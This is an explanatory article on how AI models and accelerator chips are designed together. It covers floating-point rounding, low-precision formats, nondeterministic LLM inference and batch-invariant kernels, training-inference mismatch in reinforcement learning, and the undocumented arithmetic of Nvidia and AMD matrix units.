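# Hardware-software co-design of AI systems and its effects on reliability, verification and oversight

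## What is hardware-software co-design, and why do AI systems rely on it?

Hardware-software co-design means designing a computer chip together with the programs that will run on it, so that each suits the other. Traditionally, a chip maker publishes the list of instructions its chip supports and programmers write for that list, so neither group needs to know much about the other's work. In AI, this separation has weakened. Companies that train large models now shape them to suit particular accelerators, which are chips built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Some of these companies also design accelerators to suit their models.

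Tahoori, Meyers and colleagues (2025), in *Special Sessions*, describe the aim as optimising models and their target hardware together, and say most of the field still does not do this. Machine-learning engineers work in software frameworks and chip engineers in separate design tools, separated by incompatible formats and proprietary interfaces. Long development times add to the difficulty. According to *Coco* (2026), a workshop paper on a software assistant for teams planning data-centre accelerators, these teams use simulations to study a chip that does not yet exist, and their companies commit billions of dollars years before it goes into service. Models keep changing in the meantime, so co-design partly depends on predicting what people will want to run.

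### One multiplication on its way down

Almost all the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a sum of products:

d = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ + c

Here the a's come from the data passing through the model, the b's are the model's learned weights, and c is a number to add, often a running total. The sums are long. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of about 7,000 numbers. When the model multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, each number in the result is the sum of about 7,000 products.

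An engineer writes this matrix multiplication as one line in a framework, usually PyTorch. The line specifies the sizes of the matrices and the number format, but not the order in which to add the 7,000 products. The framework passes the line to a compiler, software that turns a description of a model into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler merges the multiplication with neighbouring operations where it can and sets the layout of the matrices in memory. It then either generates a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on the accelerator) or calls one that a specialist has written by hand.

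The kernel does most of the organising. It cuts the matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's fast local memory, copies the tiles in and keeps the running totals. To use the whole chip, it may split the 7,000 products into, say, four groups, total each group in a different place and add the four subtotals at the end. The driver, a program on the host computer, loads the kernel onto the accelerator, reserves memory and queues the job. On Nvidia's chips, the driver sometimes also translates the kernel from PTX, an instruction language that Nvidia documents, into the chip's native instructions, which are mostly undocumented. Firmware, the low-level software stored on the device, has already started the chip by then and manages its clocks and power. The lowest layer is the matrix unit, the circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers and adds up the products. Nvidia calls its version a tensor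 core.

### Why the order of adding matters

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result on a chip, though not on paper, because of the way chips store numbers. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point, much like scientific notation with powers of two instead of ten. Because the number of digits is limited, there are gaps between the numbers a format can hold, and the gaps widen as the numbers grow. The chip rounds a result that falls in a gap to one of the numbers on either side.

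Take a format with four significant bits. Between 8 and 16 it holds every whole number, but between 16 and 32 it holds only the even ones. Now add a = 16, b = 0.75 and c = 0.75, rounding to the nearest available number after each step:

- (a + b) + c: 16 + 0.75 = 16.75, which rounds to 16. Adding 0.75 again gives 16.75, which again rounds to 16.
- a + (b + c): 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, which the format holds exactly. Then 16 + 1.5 = 17.5, which rounds to 18.

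The true answer is 17.5. Both calculations followed the rounding rule at every step, yet their results differ by 2. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the way the numbers are grouped can change the result. Using more digits reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, and it also cannot represent odd integers above 16,777,216.

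The earlier line of PyTorch does not specify the order of the additions. The compiler, the kernel and the matrix unit determine it, so a change to any of them can change the last digits of the result even if the model, its weights and its input stay the same.

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, list the formats available on Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. These are the ones that come up most often in AI:

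| Format | Total bits | Significant bits | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision (fp32) | 32 | 24 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Half precision (fp16) | 16 | 11 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp8, E4M3 variant | 8 | 4 | 448 |
| fp8, E5M2 variant | 8 | 3 | 57,344 |
| fp4, E2M1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The names of the small formats give the number of exponent bits (E) and stored digits (M). Numbers also have a leading 1 that the chip does not need to store, so E4M3, with three stored digits, is the format with four significant bits in the example. DeepSeek and others use E4M3 in practice. The only positive values in fp4 are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

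### Moving numbers costs more than multiplying them

Such crude formats are attractive because arithmetic rarely limits a language model's speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that memory is the defining constraint. For example, OpenAI's Jalapeño, announced in June 2026, is an accelerator for inference, the running of models that are already trained. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives its memory speed as up to 15.4 terabytes per second and its peak arithmetic as 3.4 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. At these peak rates, the chip can do about 220 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive from memory.

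A model writing text for a single user cannot use anything like that. It produces one token at a time, and for each token it must read every active weight. An 8-bit weight fills one byte and takes part in one multiplication and one addition, after which the chip needs the next weight. Two operations out of a possible 220 means that the matrix units are busy less than one per cent of the time. The usual remedy is to process many users' requests as a batch, so that each weight does more work per trip; on these figures it would take about 110 requests to balance memory and arithmetic. (Batching has a side effect on reproducibility, since a kernel may add in a different order when the batch size changes.)

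The other remedy is to use fewer bits for each number. Halving the bits per weight doubles the number of weights that arrive each second and shrinks the multiplier circuits, so more of them fit on the chip. Jalapeño's peak rises from 3.4 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits to 13.4 quadrillion at 4 bits. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits and half a terabyte at 4. With 216 gigabytes of memory per chip, just holding the weights takes ten chips at 16 bits and three at 4.

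Hardware and software designers have had to work together to make shorter number formats usable. A format whose largest value is 448, or 6, cannot hold a neural network's numbers without rescaling. The software has to rescale them in small groups, store one scale factor per group and undo the scaling afterwards. DeepSeek used one factor for every 128 data values and one for every block of 128 by 128 weights. The best group size depends on how much accuracy the model can lose and how efficiently the chip can apply the factors, so hardware and software designers have to choose it together. In trial runs on models of 16 billion and 230 billion weights, Zhao and colleagues found that 8-bit training, done carefully, reduced relative accuracy by less than 0.25 per cent compared with 16-bit training. They report that DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open model to use 8-bit arithmetic in training.

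### Google's TPU and its compiler

Google has practised co-design for longer than the other model makers. Its first TPU, which went into its data centres in 2015, had a matrix unit with 65,536 multipliers in a 256 by 256 grid. The unit is a systolic array, in which weights stay in place while data passes from each multiplier to its neighbour, so each number fetched from memory is used in many multiplications.

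A large grid is efficient only when the matrices fill it. A 256 by 256 weight matrix exactly fills a grid of that size, but a 300 by 300 matrix needs four passes. Those passes have room for 262,144 weights and hold only 90,000, so about two thirds of the capacity is wasted. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) call such drops in efficiency "performance cliffs" and note that chips with very large arrays can need big batches or exactly divisible model dimensions to avoid them. People who design models for TPUs therefore tend to choose dimensions that divide evenly, so what looks like a modelling choice may have been made to suit the chip.

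XLA, Google's compiler for these chips, also helps fit models to the hardware. It takes in the whole graph of a model's operations, merges neighbouring operations so that intermediate results stay on the chip, and pads matrices with zeros when their dimensions don't suit the hardware. It also controls memory more directly than a compiler for an ordinary processor can. An ordinary processor uses a cache, which automatically keeps data the program is likely to need next. The TPU, like most accelerators, has local memory that software manages explicitly, which makes the timing of transfers much more predictable. In this case, tight coupling makes the machine easier to predict but harder to inspect. Google recompiles models for each new generation of TPU, so it can change the chip's native instructions each time, and outsiders have no stable instruction list to use as a reference.

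### DeepSeek-V3, a model shaped by someone else's chip

DeepSeek did not control its hardware. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100 in which Nvidia cut the bandwidth between chips inside a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations. The lower bandwidth influenced the model's design.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its 671 billion weights are divided among many sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only 37 billion of the weights. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. If those eight experts were on eight different servers, the token could need eight trips across the network between servers, which in practice carries about 40 gigabytes per second per chip, compared with 160 inside a server. So DeepSeek put 32 experts on each server and restricted each token to experts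 on at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network once per server and then travels to its experts over the faster internal links. DeepSeek added the restriction because of one cluster's wiring, but it is now part of how the model chooses its experts, so someone running V3 on quite different hardware still has to apply it to get the same outputs.

How far communication governs speed is clear from a calculation that Zhao and colleagues make for serving the model. Suppose each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token travels to nine experts as 7,000 one-byte numbers and comes back as 7,000 two-byte numbers, over a link of 50 gigabytes per second:

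(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

The scheme alternates between two half-batches, which doubles the time per layer. The model has 61 layers, so each token takes at least 14.76 milliseconds, which limits output to about 67 tokens per second. This estimate assumes that arithmetic adds no time. With the 900-gigabyte-per-second links in Nvidia's later GB200 racks, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second, but that figure was untested when published.

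The need to save memory also shaped V3's design. A model stores vectors for every token of a conversation to avoid recomputing them. V3 compresses these to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token conversation therefore takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

In one failed attempt, the team invented a logarithmic number format that preserved training accuracy better than the standard 8-bit formats in tests on models of around 7 billion weights. But the H800 had no fast way to convert to and from the new format, and conversion would have added 50 to 100 per cent overhead to communication. The team dropped it in favour of a less accurate format that Nvidia had already built into the chip's circuits.

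Much of the paper is a list of requests to chip makers. The H800's matrix units keep only 13 fraction bits when adding 8-bit products, which DeepSeek's engineers found affected the stability of training large models. They ask for 32-bit accumulation, or at least configurable precision. They also want matrix units that apply scale factors themselves, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips now do, and separate circuits for communication, because passing messages occupied up to 20 of each chip's main processing cores during training. Finally, they ask for diagnostic tools that customers can run themselves and better defences against silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error signal. The engineers found ways around slow links and low-precision accumulation because they could measure them, but they had only software heuristics against silent faults,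 and they call these insufficient.

### Jalapeño, a chip shaped by its maker's models

OpenAI has instead fitted a chip to its software. OpenAI (2026) says that it designed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom around its own roadmap of models, kernels and serving systems. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's rivals have chip designs of their own or are said to be developing them. Jalapeño is not meant for training, for which OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia.

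Sources disagree about how closely the Jalapeño chip is tied to OpenAI's models. Shan and colleagues argue that press coverage has this wrong and that it is a general inference chip. They have decent evidence, having watched it run two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, as well as OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek's compressed attention until it began the benchmark. On those three models, OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt at peak throughput than leading commercial systems, and 1.7 to 3.6 times lower latency (Business Standard, 2026). The tests used short single exchanges, which are easier to tune for than the long, many-step sessions of AI agents. Still, a chip made only for OpenAI's models would not achieve these results. Jalapeño seems to be tied to serving large language models in general more than to any one model.

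Some parts of the chip's design make it more predictable, and others make it less so. Each of its 64 core slices has its own slice of memory, which Tom's Hardware says is meant to guarantee predictable delays. But the cores execute instructions out of order, and they use a cache rather than the software-managed memory of other accelerators, so they depend on fetching data before the program needs it. Shan and colleagues call this "less predictable and more difficult to reason about". To deal with this, OpenAI has Codex, its AI coding agent, search for kernels that run well. Some of these kernels are about 3,000 lines of low-level code, and OpenAI tests them with correctness checks and a custom error-finding tool. SemiAnalysis confirmed that the models scored about as well on a set of school mathematics problems as they do on Nvidia's chips. This suggests that the answers are of similar quality,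 but it does not establish that the two chips compute the same numbers.

### What the vendor promises and what the chip does

A documented interface commits the vendor to what each instruction does, so a chip that does something else is defective. Observed behaviour, by contrast, is whatever a chip does when someone tries it. IEEE 754, the main standard for floating-point arithmetic, is an example of a documented interface. Under its default rounding rule, adding two 32-bit numbers on any compliant chip gives the 32-bit number nearest to the true sum.

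Matrix units come with no such guarantee because they do not follow IEEE 754. Khattak and Mikaitis explain that rounding after every multiplication and addition would take expensive circuitry that AI work may not justify, and that vendors seldom document what the units do instead. Researchers have to find out by testing the units with numbers for which two possible designs would give different bits. Such tests have shown, for instance, that Nvidia's V100 adds four products to the running total at once, while its successor, the A100, adds eight. The same matrix multiplication can therefore give different results on the two chips without violating any guarantee from Nvidia.

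Knowledge of this kind is useful, but it is not a specification. Khattak and Mikaitis test their software imitations of Nvidia's units against the real ones on about ten million random inputs, and refine them until every bit matches. A sum of 16 products of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. Matching on ten million of them is good reason to expect a match on another random input, but not to expect that the imitation will match the next chip.

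Co-design changes who knows how the hardware behaves. A company that builds both the compiler and the chip does not need to probe its own matrix units to learn how they work, and it can fix the order of every addition. Tahoori and colleagues argue that reliability and security must be part of the joint design from the start because nobody can add them properly later. But the same company has less reason to document its design. Vendors publish instruction lists because outside programmers need them. When an interface's only users work at the company that designed it, they can ask the designers directly, and the interface can change with the next software release. An auditor or customer can then observe the system's behaviour but has no specification to compare it with. It is therefore an open question whether co-design makes AI systems more predictable, because one company controls both hardware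 and software, or less predictable, because nobody specifies the interface between them any more.

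## Why can the same model answer the same question differently from one run to the next?

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The same question often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the answer should stay the same. This happens even when people run an open model on their own machines.

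*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues against the usual explanation, which is that an accelerator runs many threads at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. That order can affect the result if each thread adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic add"), because the rounding depends on the order of addition. But the forward pass, which computes the next token from the input, normally contains no atomic adds. Its kernels either keep each sum on one core or combine the subtotals in a fixed order, with almost no loss of speed. A simple test supports this, since a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times produces the same bits every time. The usual explanation fits training better, because the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, sometimes does use atomic adds.

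### Other people's requests

The batch of requests that a server processes together varies from run to run. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same bits, but each user controls only one request in the set. The number of other requests depends on how busy the server is, and kernels divide up their additions according to the size of the batch. For example, a kernel may add the 7,000 products behind one number in four groups when the server is quiet, but in a single running total when it is busy. Batch invariance would prevent this, because it means that a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the chip processes with it.

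Thinking Machines Lab shows the effect of batch size with one matrix multiplication. A GPU first multiplies a single row of a matrix, then all 2,048 rows together, and the results for that row differ by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because it adds products of up to about a million that largely cancel out. Each calculation gives the same result every time it is repeated, so random timing cannot explain the difference. Servers that use TPUs or CPUs have the same problem.

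### Three operations that involve sums

Most operations in a language model treat each number separately, so the batch cannot affect them. The exceptions are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. The common version, RMSNorm, divides each number by the root of the mean square:

yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √(mean of all x²)

Computing the mean requires summing each token's whole list. With 200 tokens, a kernel can keep every core busy by giving each one whole lists. With only four tokens, most cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each list across several cores and combines their subtotals, which changes the rounding. The easiest remedy is never to split a list. Small batches then run less efficiently, but they still finish quickly.

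In matrix multiplication, the kernel assigns each tile of the result to a core. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy every core of a large GPU. Kernels therefore often split each sum among several cores, a technique called split-K. They may also use a different matrix-unit instruction for small batches, which may add the numbers in a different order. To make the operation batch-invariant, engineers compile one configuration and use it for every size. Thinking Machines Lab reported that this was about 20 per cent slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger slowdown. On a matrix from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, cuBLAS peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194 trillion. That kernel did not use some features of newer chips, so part of the gap reflects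 unfinished engineering.

Attention is the hardest of the three. It compares each new token with all the earlier ones, whose vectors the server keeps in memory, so its sums run along the whole conversation. While the model is writing, each request has only one new token at a time, so the kernel may have to split the conversation into pieces to keep the chip busy. Ordinary kernels use as many pieces as will fill the chip, such as four pieces of 250 tokens for a 1,000-token conversation. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead, which gives three of 256 tokens and one of 232 regardless of load. The kernel must also treat stored and new tokens as one sequence. If it works in blocks of 32, 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones take five blocks when handled separately but four when handled together.

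Even after the kernels are fixed, answers can vary if the serving software chooses between kernels according to the batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the source code does not show which kernels are interchangeable. For one mixture-of-experts model, 18 configurations of a kernel agreed bit for bit with the one a popular server uses in its deterministic mode. In a separate test, two tile widths of an attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 output probabilities. Trying every configuration of that attention kernel once would take a four-GPU server almost five days.

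### Eighty answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The server produced 80 distinct answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

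Rounding matters mainly when no token is clearly the most probable, so two runs can agree for a hundred tokens before they split. When only two tokens compete, the probability p of the first depends on the difference between their scores, and a small change ε in that difference changes p by about p(1 − p)ε. This is a quarter of ε at p = 0.5, but only about a hundredth at p = 0.99. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, confirmed the pattern by running each prompt 50 times alongside varying other prompts. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed, and the results were similar on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. Gond and colleagues found that answers often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference and hardly at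 all after it.

This variation barely affects average scores. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters at three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. Someone comparing two models on a benchmark can usually ignore such differences, but they matter more to someone investigating why a model gave a particular answer.

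### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that the team behind SGLang, vLLM's main open-source rival, adopted the same kernels later the same month and cut the average slowdown to 34 per cent. The team still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

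Deterministic modes slow responses more when models are larger and traffic is heavier. On models of 30 and 70 billion weights spread over four GPUs, Xin and colleagues measured delays per token of 1.6 to 6.3 times the standard in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM's. The largest slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them. Requests that don't need repeatable answers can also be slowed. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels.

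Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking tokens after generating them. It relies on the observation that most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape, regardless of which requests are in it.

1. The server generates tokens the fast way, in whatever batch is convenient, but does not yet release them to the user.
2. After a fixed number of tokens, it runs them through the same model again in a block of constant size, adding dummy tokens if necessary. Because the size never changes, this second pass is repeatable.
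3. If both passes chose the same tokens, the server releases them. Otherwise it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the second pass's choice at that point, discards the rest and resumes from there.
4. It replaces the vectors stored during the fast pass with those from the second pass, so that rounding differences do not carry over into later tokens.

Checking is fast because the chip can process existing tokens in parallel, but it must generate new ones one at a time. Longer blocks make each check more efficient but waste more work after a mismatch. The share of tokens recomputed rose from 7 per cent with blocks of 32 tokens to 46 per cent with blocks of 256, so LLM-42 checks short blocks from several requests together. In the test where one request out of 11 had to be repeatable, it produced 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be repeatable, it recomputed between zero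 and 11 per cent of tokens across eight offline workloads. Each check in the prototype briefly pauses every request on the server, and the prototype cannot reuse stored vectors from earlier turns of a conversation.

Later systems reduced the slowdown further. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes the few values (six for Llama 3.1 70B) through which the batch affects the choice between them. When tuned to the expected traffic, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. Tuning for the wrong kind of traffic could make it four times slower than the right tuning. Xin and colleagues found Detent faster than their port of LLM-42 at every request rate they tried, even when only 2 per cent of LLM-42's requests had to be repeatable. On offline batches of long documents, however, LLM-42 was slightly faster when a small share of requests had to be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026)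 and *BlockLock* (2026) instead hold the shape of the batch constant, which added 5 to 7 per cent to the delay for BlockLock in groups of four requests.

DeepSeek went furthest in redesigning its software to make the system more predictable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. DeepSeek's engineers replaced cuBLAS throughout with their own library and wrote two attention kernels, one for full batches and one for leftovers, that add numbers in the same order. For the backward pass, they replaced atomic adds with a separate buffer for each core and summed the buffers in a fixed sequence. They report that batch-invariant attention adds negligible overhead and that their matrix multiplication matches or beats split-K in most major scenarios.

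### What was on offer by late 2026

Users of open-source software could by then get deterministic output, but only by switching on an optional mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It covers Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, AMD's Instinct chips and Intel's GPUs, whereas vLLM's earlier guide listed only Nvidia's H and B series. The tested models include DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists support for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei hardware. SGLang's mode is off by default and also works at temperatures above zero. The user supplies a seed, a number that determines the random choices, and the same seed always gives the same answer. vLLM-Ascend's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta version for Huawei's Ascend chips, which covers two product lines and needs a special library of operations.

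Chip vendors supply some of the hardware and software needed for repeatable answers. When a model is split across several GPUs, they have to add their partial results together, and some methods do this in an order that depends on a token's position in the batch. Nvidia's newer software includes a method that keeps the order consistent. Its network switches can also add deterministically on recent chips, though the source Thinking Machines Lab gives for this is the GitHub issues of Nvidia's communication library. Serving software has to work around the routines that vary, and vLLM's batch-invariant mode disables several of them.

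### Training on a slightly different model's answers

Rounding differences do more damage in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes answers to problems, a program grades them, and training makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely. Developers usually generate the answers with fast serving software such as vLLM and update the weights with separate training software. Both load the same weights but use different kernels, and *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that they may round at different places in the calculation. The model therefore behaves slightly differently in the training software than it did when it wrote the answers.

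Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, measure the mismatch for each token as

δ = log p(training) − log p(generation)

where each p is the probability that one of the two programs gives the token. With identical arithmetic, δ is always zero. In their runs the average was small, but some tokens had a δ of nearly 1 in size, which means that one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

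The standard method of training assumes that the answers came from the model it is updating. A common correction, importance weighting, multiplies each token's influence by the probability the training software gives it divided by the probability the generating software gave it. If those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the token counts one and a half times. This adjusts for the difference in probabilities, but the update still improves the model as the training software computes it, not as the generating software does. Zhong and colleagues found that in the first ten steps of a small run, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved the wrong way, down for good answers or up for bad ones, compared with none when the arithmetic matched.

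VeXact is a generator built to match the training software bit for bit, so comparing it with vLLM while keeping everything else the same isolates the effect of a mismatch between generator and training software. With vLLM, a 30-billion-weight model's reward on its training problems began to decline after step 280, falling from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the two rewards kept rising, to 0.753 and 0.534. Xin and colleagues repeated a training recipe already known to collapse, and the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with standard software but reached 0.843 with the matched version. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a matched run on a small model also learned faster and reached a higher reward, but it ran 2.4 times slower. Detent has since reduced the extra time per token to between 3 and 18 per cent in its training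 tests.

These results are strong evidence that rounding alone can ruin a training run, but they don't show that exact matching is the only cure. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, training collapsed without a correction but went smoothly with either importance weighting or matched arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues came close to VeXact's results by capping extreme weights and discarding answers with a large total mismatch, although they needed VeXact as a reference to judge the settings. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists other remedies, such as replaying the generator's choice of experts during training, or using fp16 instead of bfloat16, which has fewer significant bits. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems and from models far smaller than the leading ones.

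### Wrong answers and other machines

A deterministic server repeats its mistakes. In the test with 1,319 mathematics problems, the 30-billion-weight model in SGLang's deterministic mode worded each answer identically at every load, and 84 of the answers were wrong. This repetition can hide a useful warning, because getting two different answers to the same question shows a user that the model's answer is uncertain. On a deterministic server, the user would have to look at the token probabilities instead. Fu and colleagues suggest that these may make it possible to estimate how fragile an answer is from a single run.

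Batch invariance does not guarantee the same results on a different machine. Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that spreading a model over a different number of GPUs also changes the order of addition. Detent's results match only for the same model, deployment and settings, so an auditor who wants to check one of its answers by running it again would need to reproduce all three. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size and found that answers were much more consistent with higher-precision 32-bit numbers, though these take twice the memory of 16-bit ones.

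In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) got bit-identical results from three generations of Nvidia GPUs, at least for the layers that consist of matrix multiplication. They made the order of addition depend only on the dimensions of the matrices, so every GPU performs the same sequence of operations. The match still depends on each chip following IEEE 754 correctly, which matrix units are not guaranteed to do.

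## What arithmetic do AI chips perform, and how is it known?

The general-purpose cores of a GPU largely follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, so anyone who knows the order of the additions can predict their results to the last bit. The matrix units, which do most of a model's arithmetic, do not follow the standard. Since 2019, outside researchers have worked out most of their undocumented rules by feeding the chips carefully chosen numbers.

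### One rounding for a whole block

To add two numbers under IEEE 754, a circuit shifts the smaller one until the exponents match, adds the digits, shifts the sum so that it begins with a 1 again (engineers call this normalising), and rounds. Adding sixteen products to a running total in this way means doing all of that sixteen times, with each addition waiting for the one before. The extra circuits also take up area that could hold more multipliers. Vendors can build such units when customers need them: the 64-bit matrix units in Nvidia's A100 and H100 follow the standard and add one product at a time. For the shorter formats that AI uses, Khattak and Mikaitis found that Nvidia's units handle a whole block of products together:

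1. The unit multiplies each pair of inputs exactly. Two fp16 numbers have 11 significant bits each, so their product has at most 22.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. It shifts all the other numbers to line up with that exponent and drops any bits that fall off the end.
4. It adds the whole block at once, as if the numbers were integers.
5. It normalises the sum and fits it to the output format. For 32-bit output, it again drops the surplus bits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

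Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so the order of the products within a block does not affect the result. The result depends on which products share a block and on how many bits remain after the third step.

Suppose a block contains the products 1, −1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁵, and the running total is zero. The exact sum is 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, or 3 × 2⁻²⁵, which is about 0.00000009. Before adding, the unit aligns all the products with the 1 and the −1, so these two determine which bits it drops even though they cancel in the sum. If the unit keeps 23 binary places after the point, it drops both small products and returns 0. With 24 places it keeps 2⁻²⁴ and drops 2⁻²⁵, and with 25 it returns the exact sum.

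Khattak and Mikaitis measured 23 places on the V100, 24 on the A100 and 25 on the H100, so three successive generations of Nvidia chip give different answers to this sum. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) did the same for three generations of AMD chip in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*. The table covers fp16 inputs with 32-bit output. Its last column comes from applying the published models to the example.

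| Chip | Products added together | Binary places kept | Sum in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | 23 | 0 |
| Nvidia A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ |
| Nvidia H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | 3 × 2⁻²⁵ |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | all | 3 × 2⁻²⁵ |
| AMD MI210, MI250 | 2, then pairs of pairs | rounds every sum to 32 bits | 3 × 2⁻²⁵ or 0 |
| AMD MI300 | 8 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ |

AMD changed its method with each generation. The MI100 adds four products and the running total exactly, then rounds once. The MI210 and MI250 add the products in pairs and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the products. In the order given above, 1 and −1 cancel and the small products remain in the sum. If the order is 1, 2⁻²⁴, −1, 2⁻²⁵, each small product is paired with a large one and lost to rounding, and the answer is 0. The MI300 aligns and truncates much as Nvidia's chips do, but it adds the running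 total after the products and rounds the final result to the nearest representable number.

A kernel that fixes the order of its additions cannot remove these differences, because they arise inside a single instruction. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software cannot make the units produce the same results.

### Sums that behave strangely

On these units, increasing one of the inputs can make the sum smaller. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi et al., 2021) identified this problem in units that add several numbers without normalising in between. On a V100, let the running total be 1 − 2⁻²⁴ and add four products of 2⁻²⁴. The total is just below 1, so its exponent is one lower than that of 1 and the unit keeps one more binary place. That place is enough to hold the small products, and the answer is 1 + 2⁻²³. If the running total is exactly 1, the unit drops all four products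 and the answer is 1. Rounding every input up therefore doesn't guarantee a safe upper limit on the sum.

The V100 can also return different sums for products with the same values. Khattak and Mikaitis added 2.25 to two products, each equal to 2⁻²³. When they made the 2.25 by multiplying 1.5 by 1.5, the chip returned 2.25 + 2⁻²². When they multiplied 1 by 2.25, it returned 2.25. The unit does not normalise its products before adding them, so 1.5 × 1.5 has an exponent of 0, while 1 × 2.25 has an exponent of 1. The larger exponent leaves one fewer binary place for the small products, so they are dropped.

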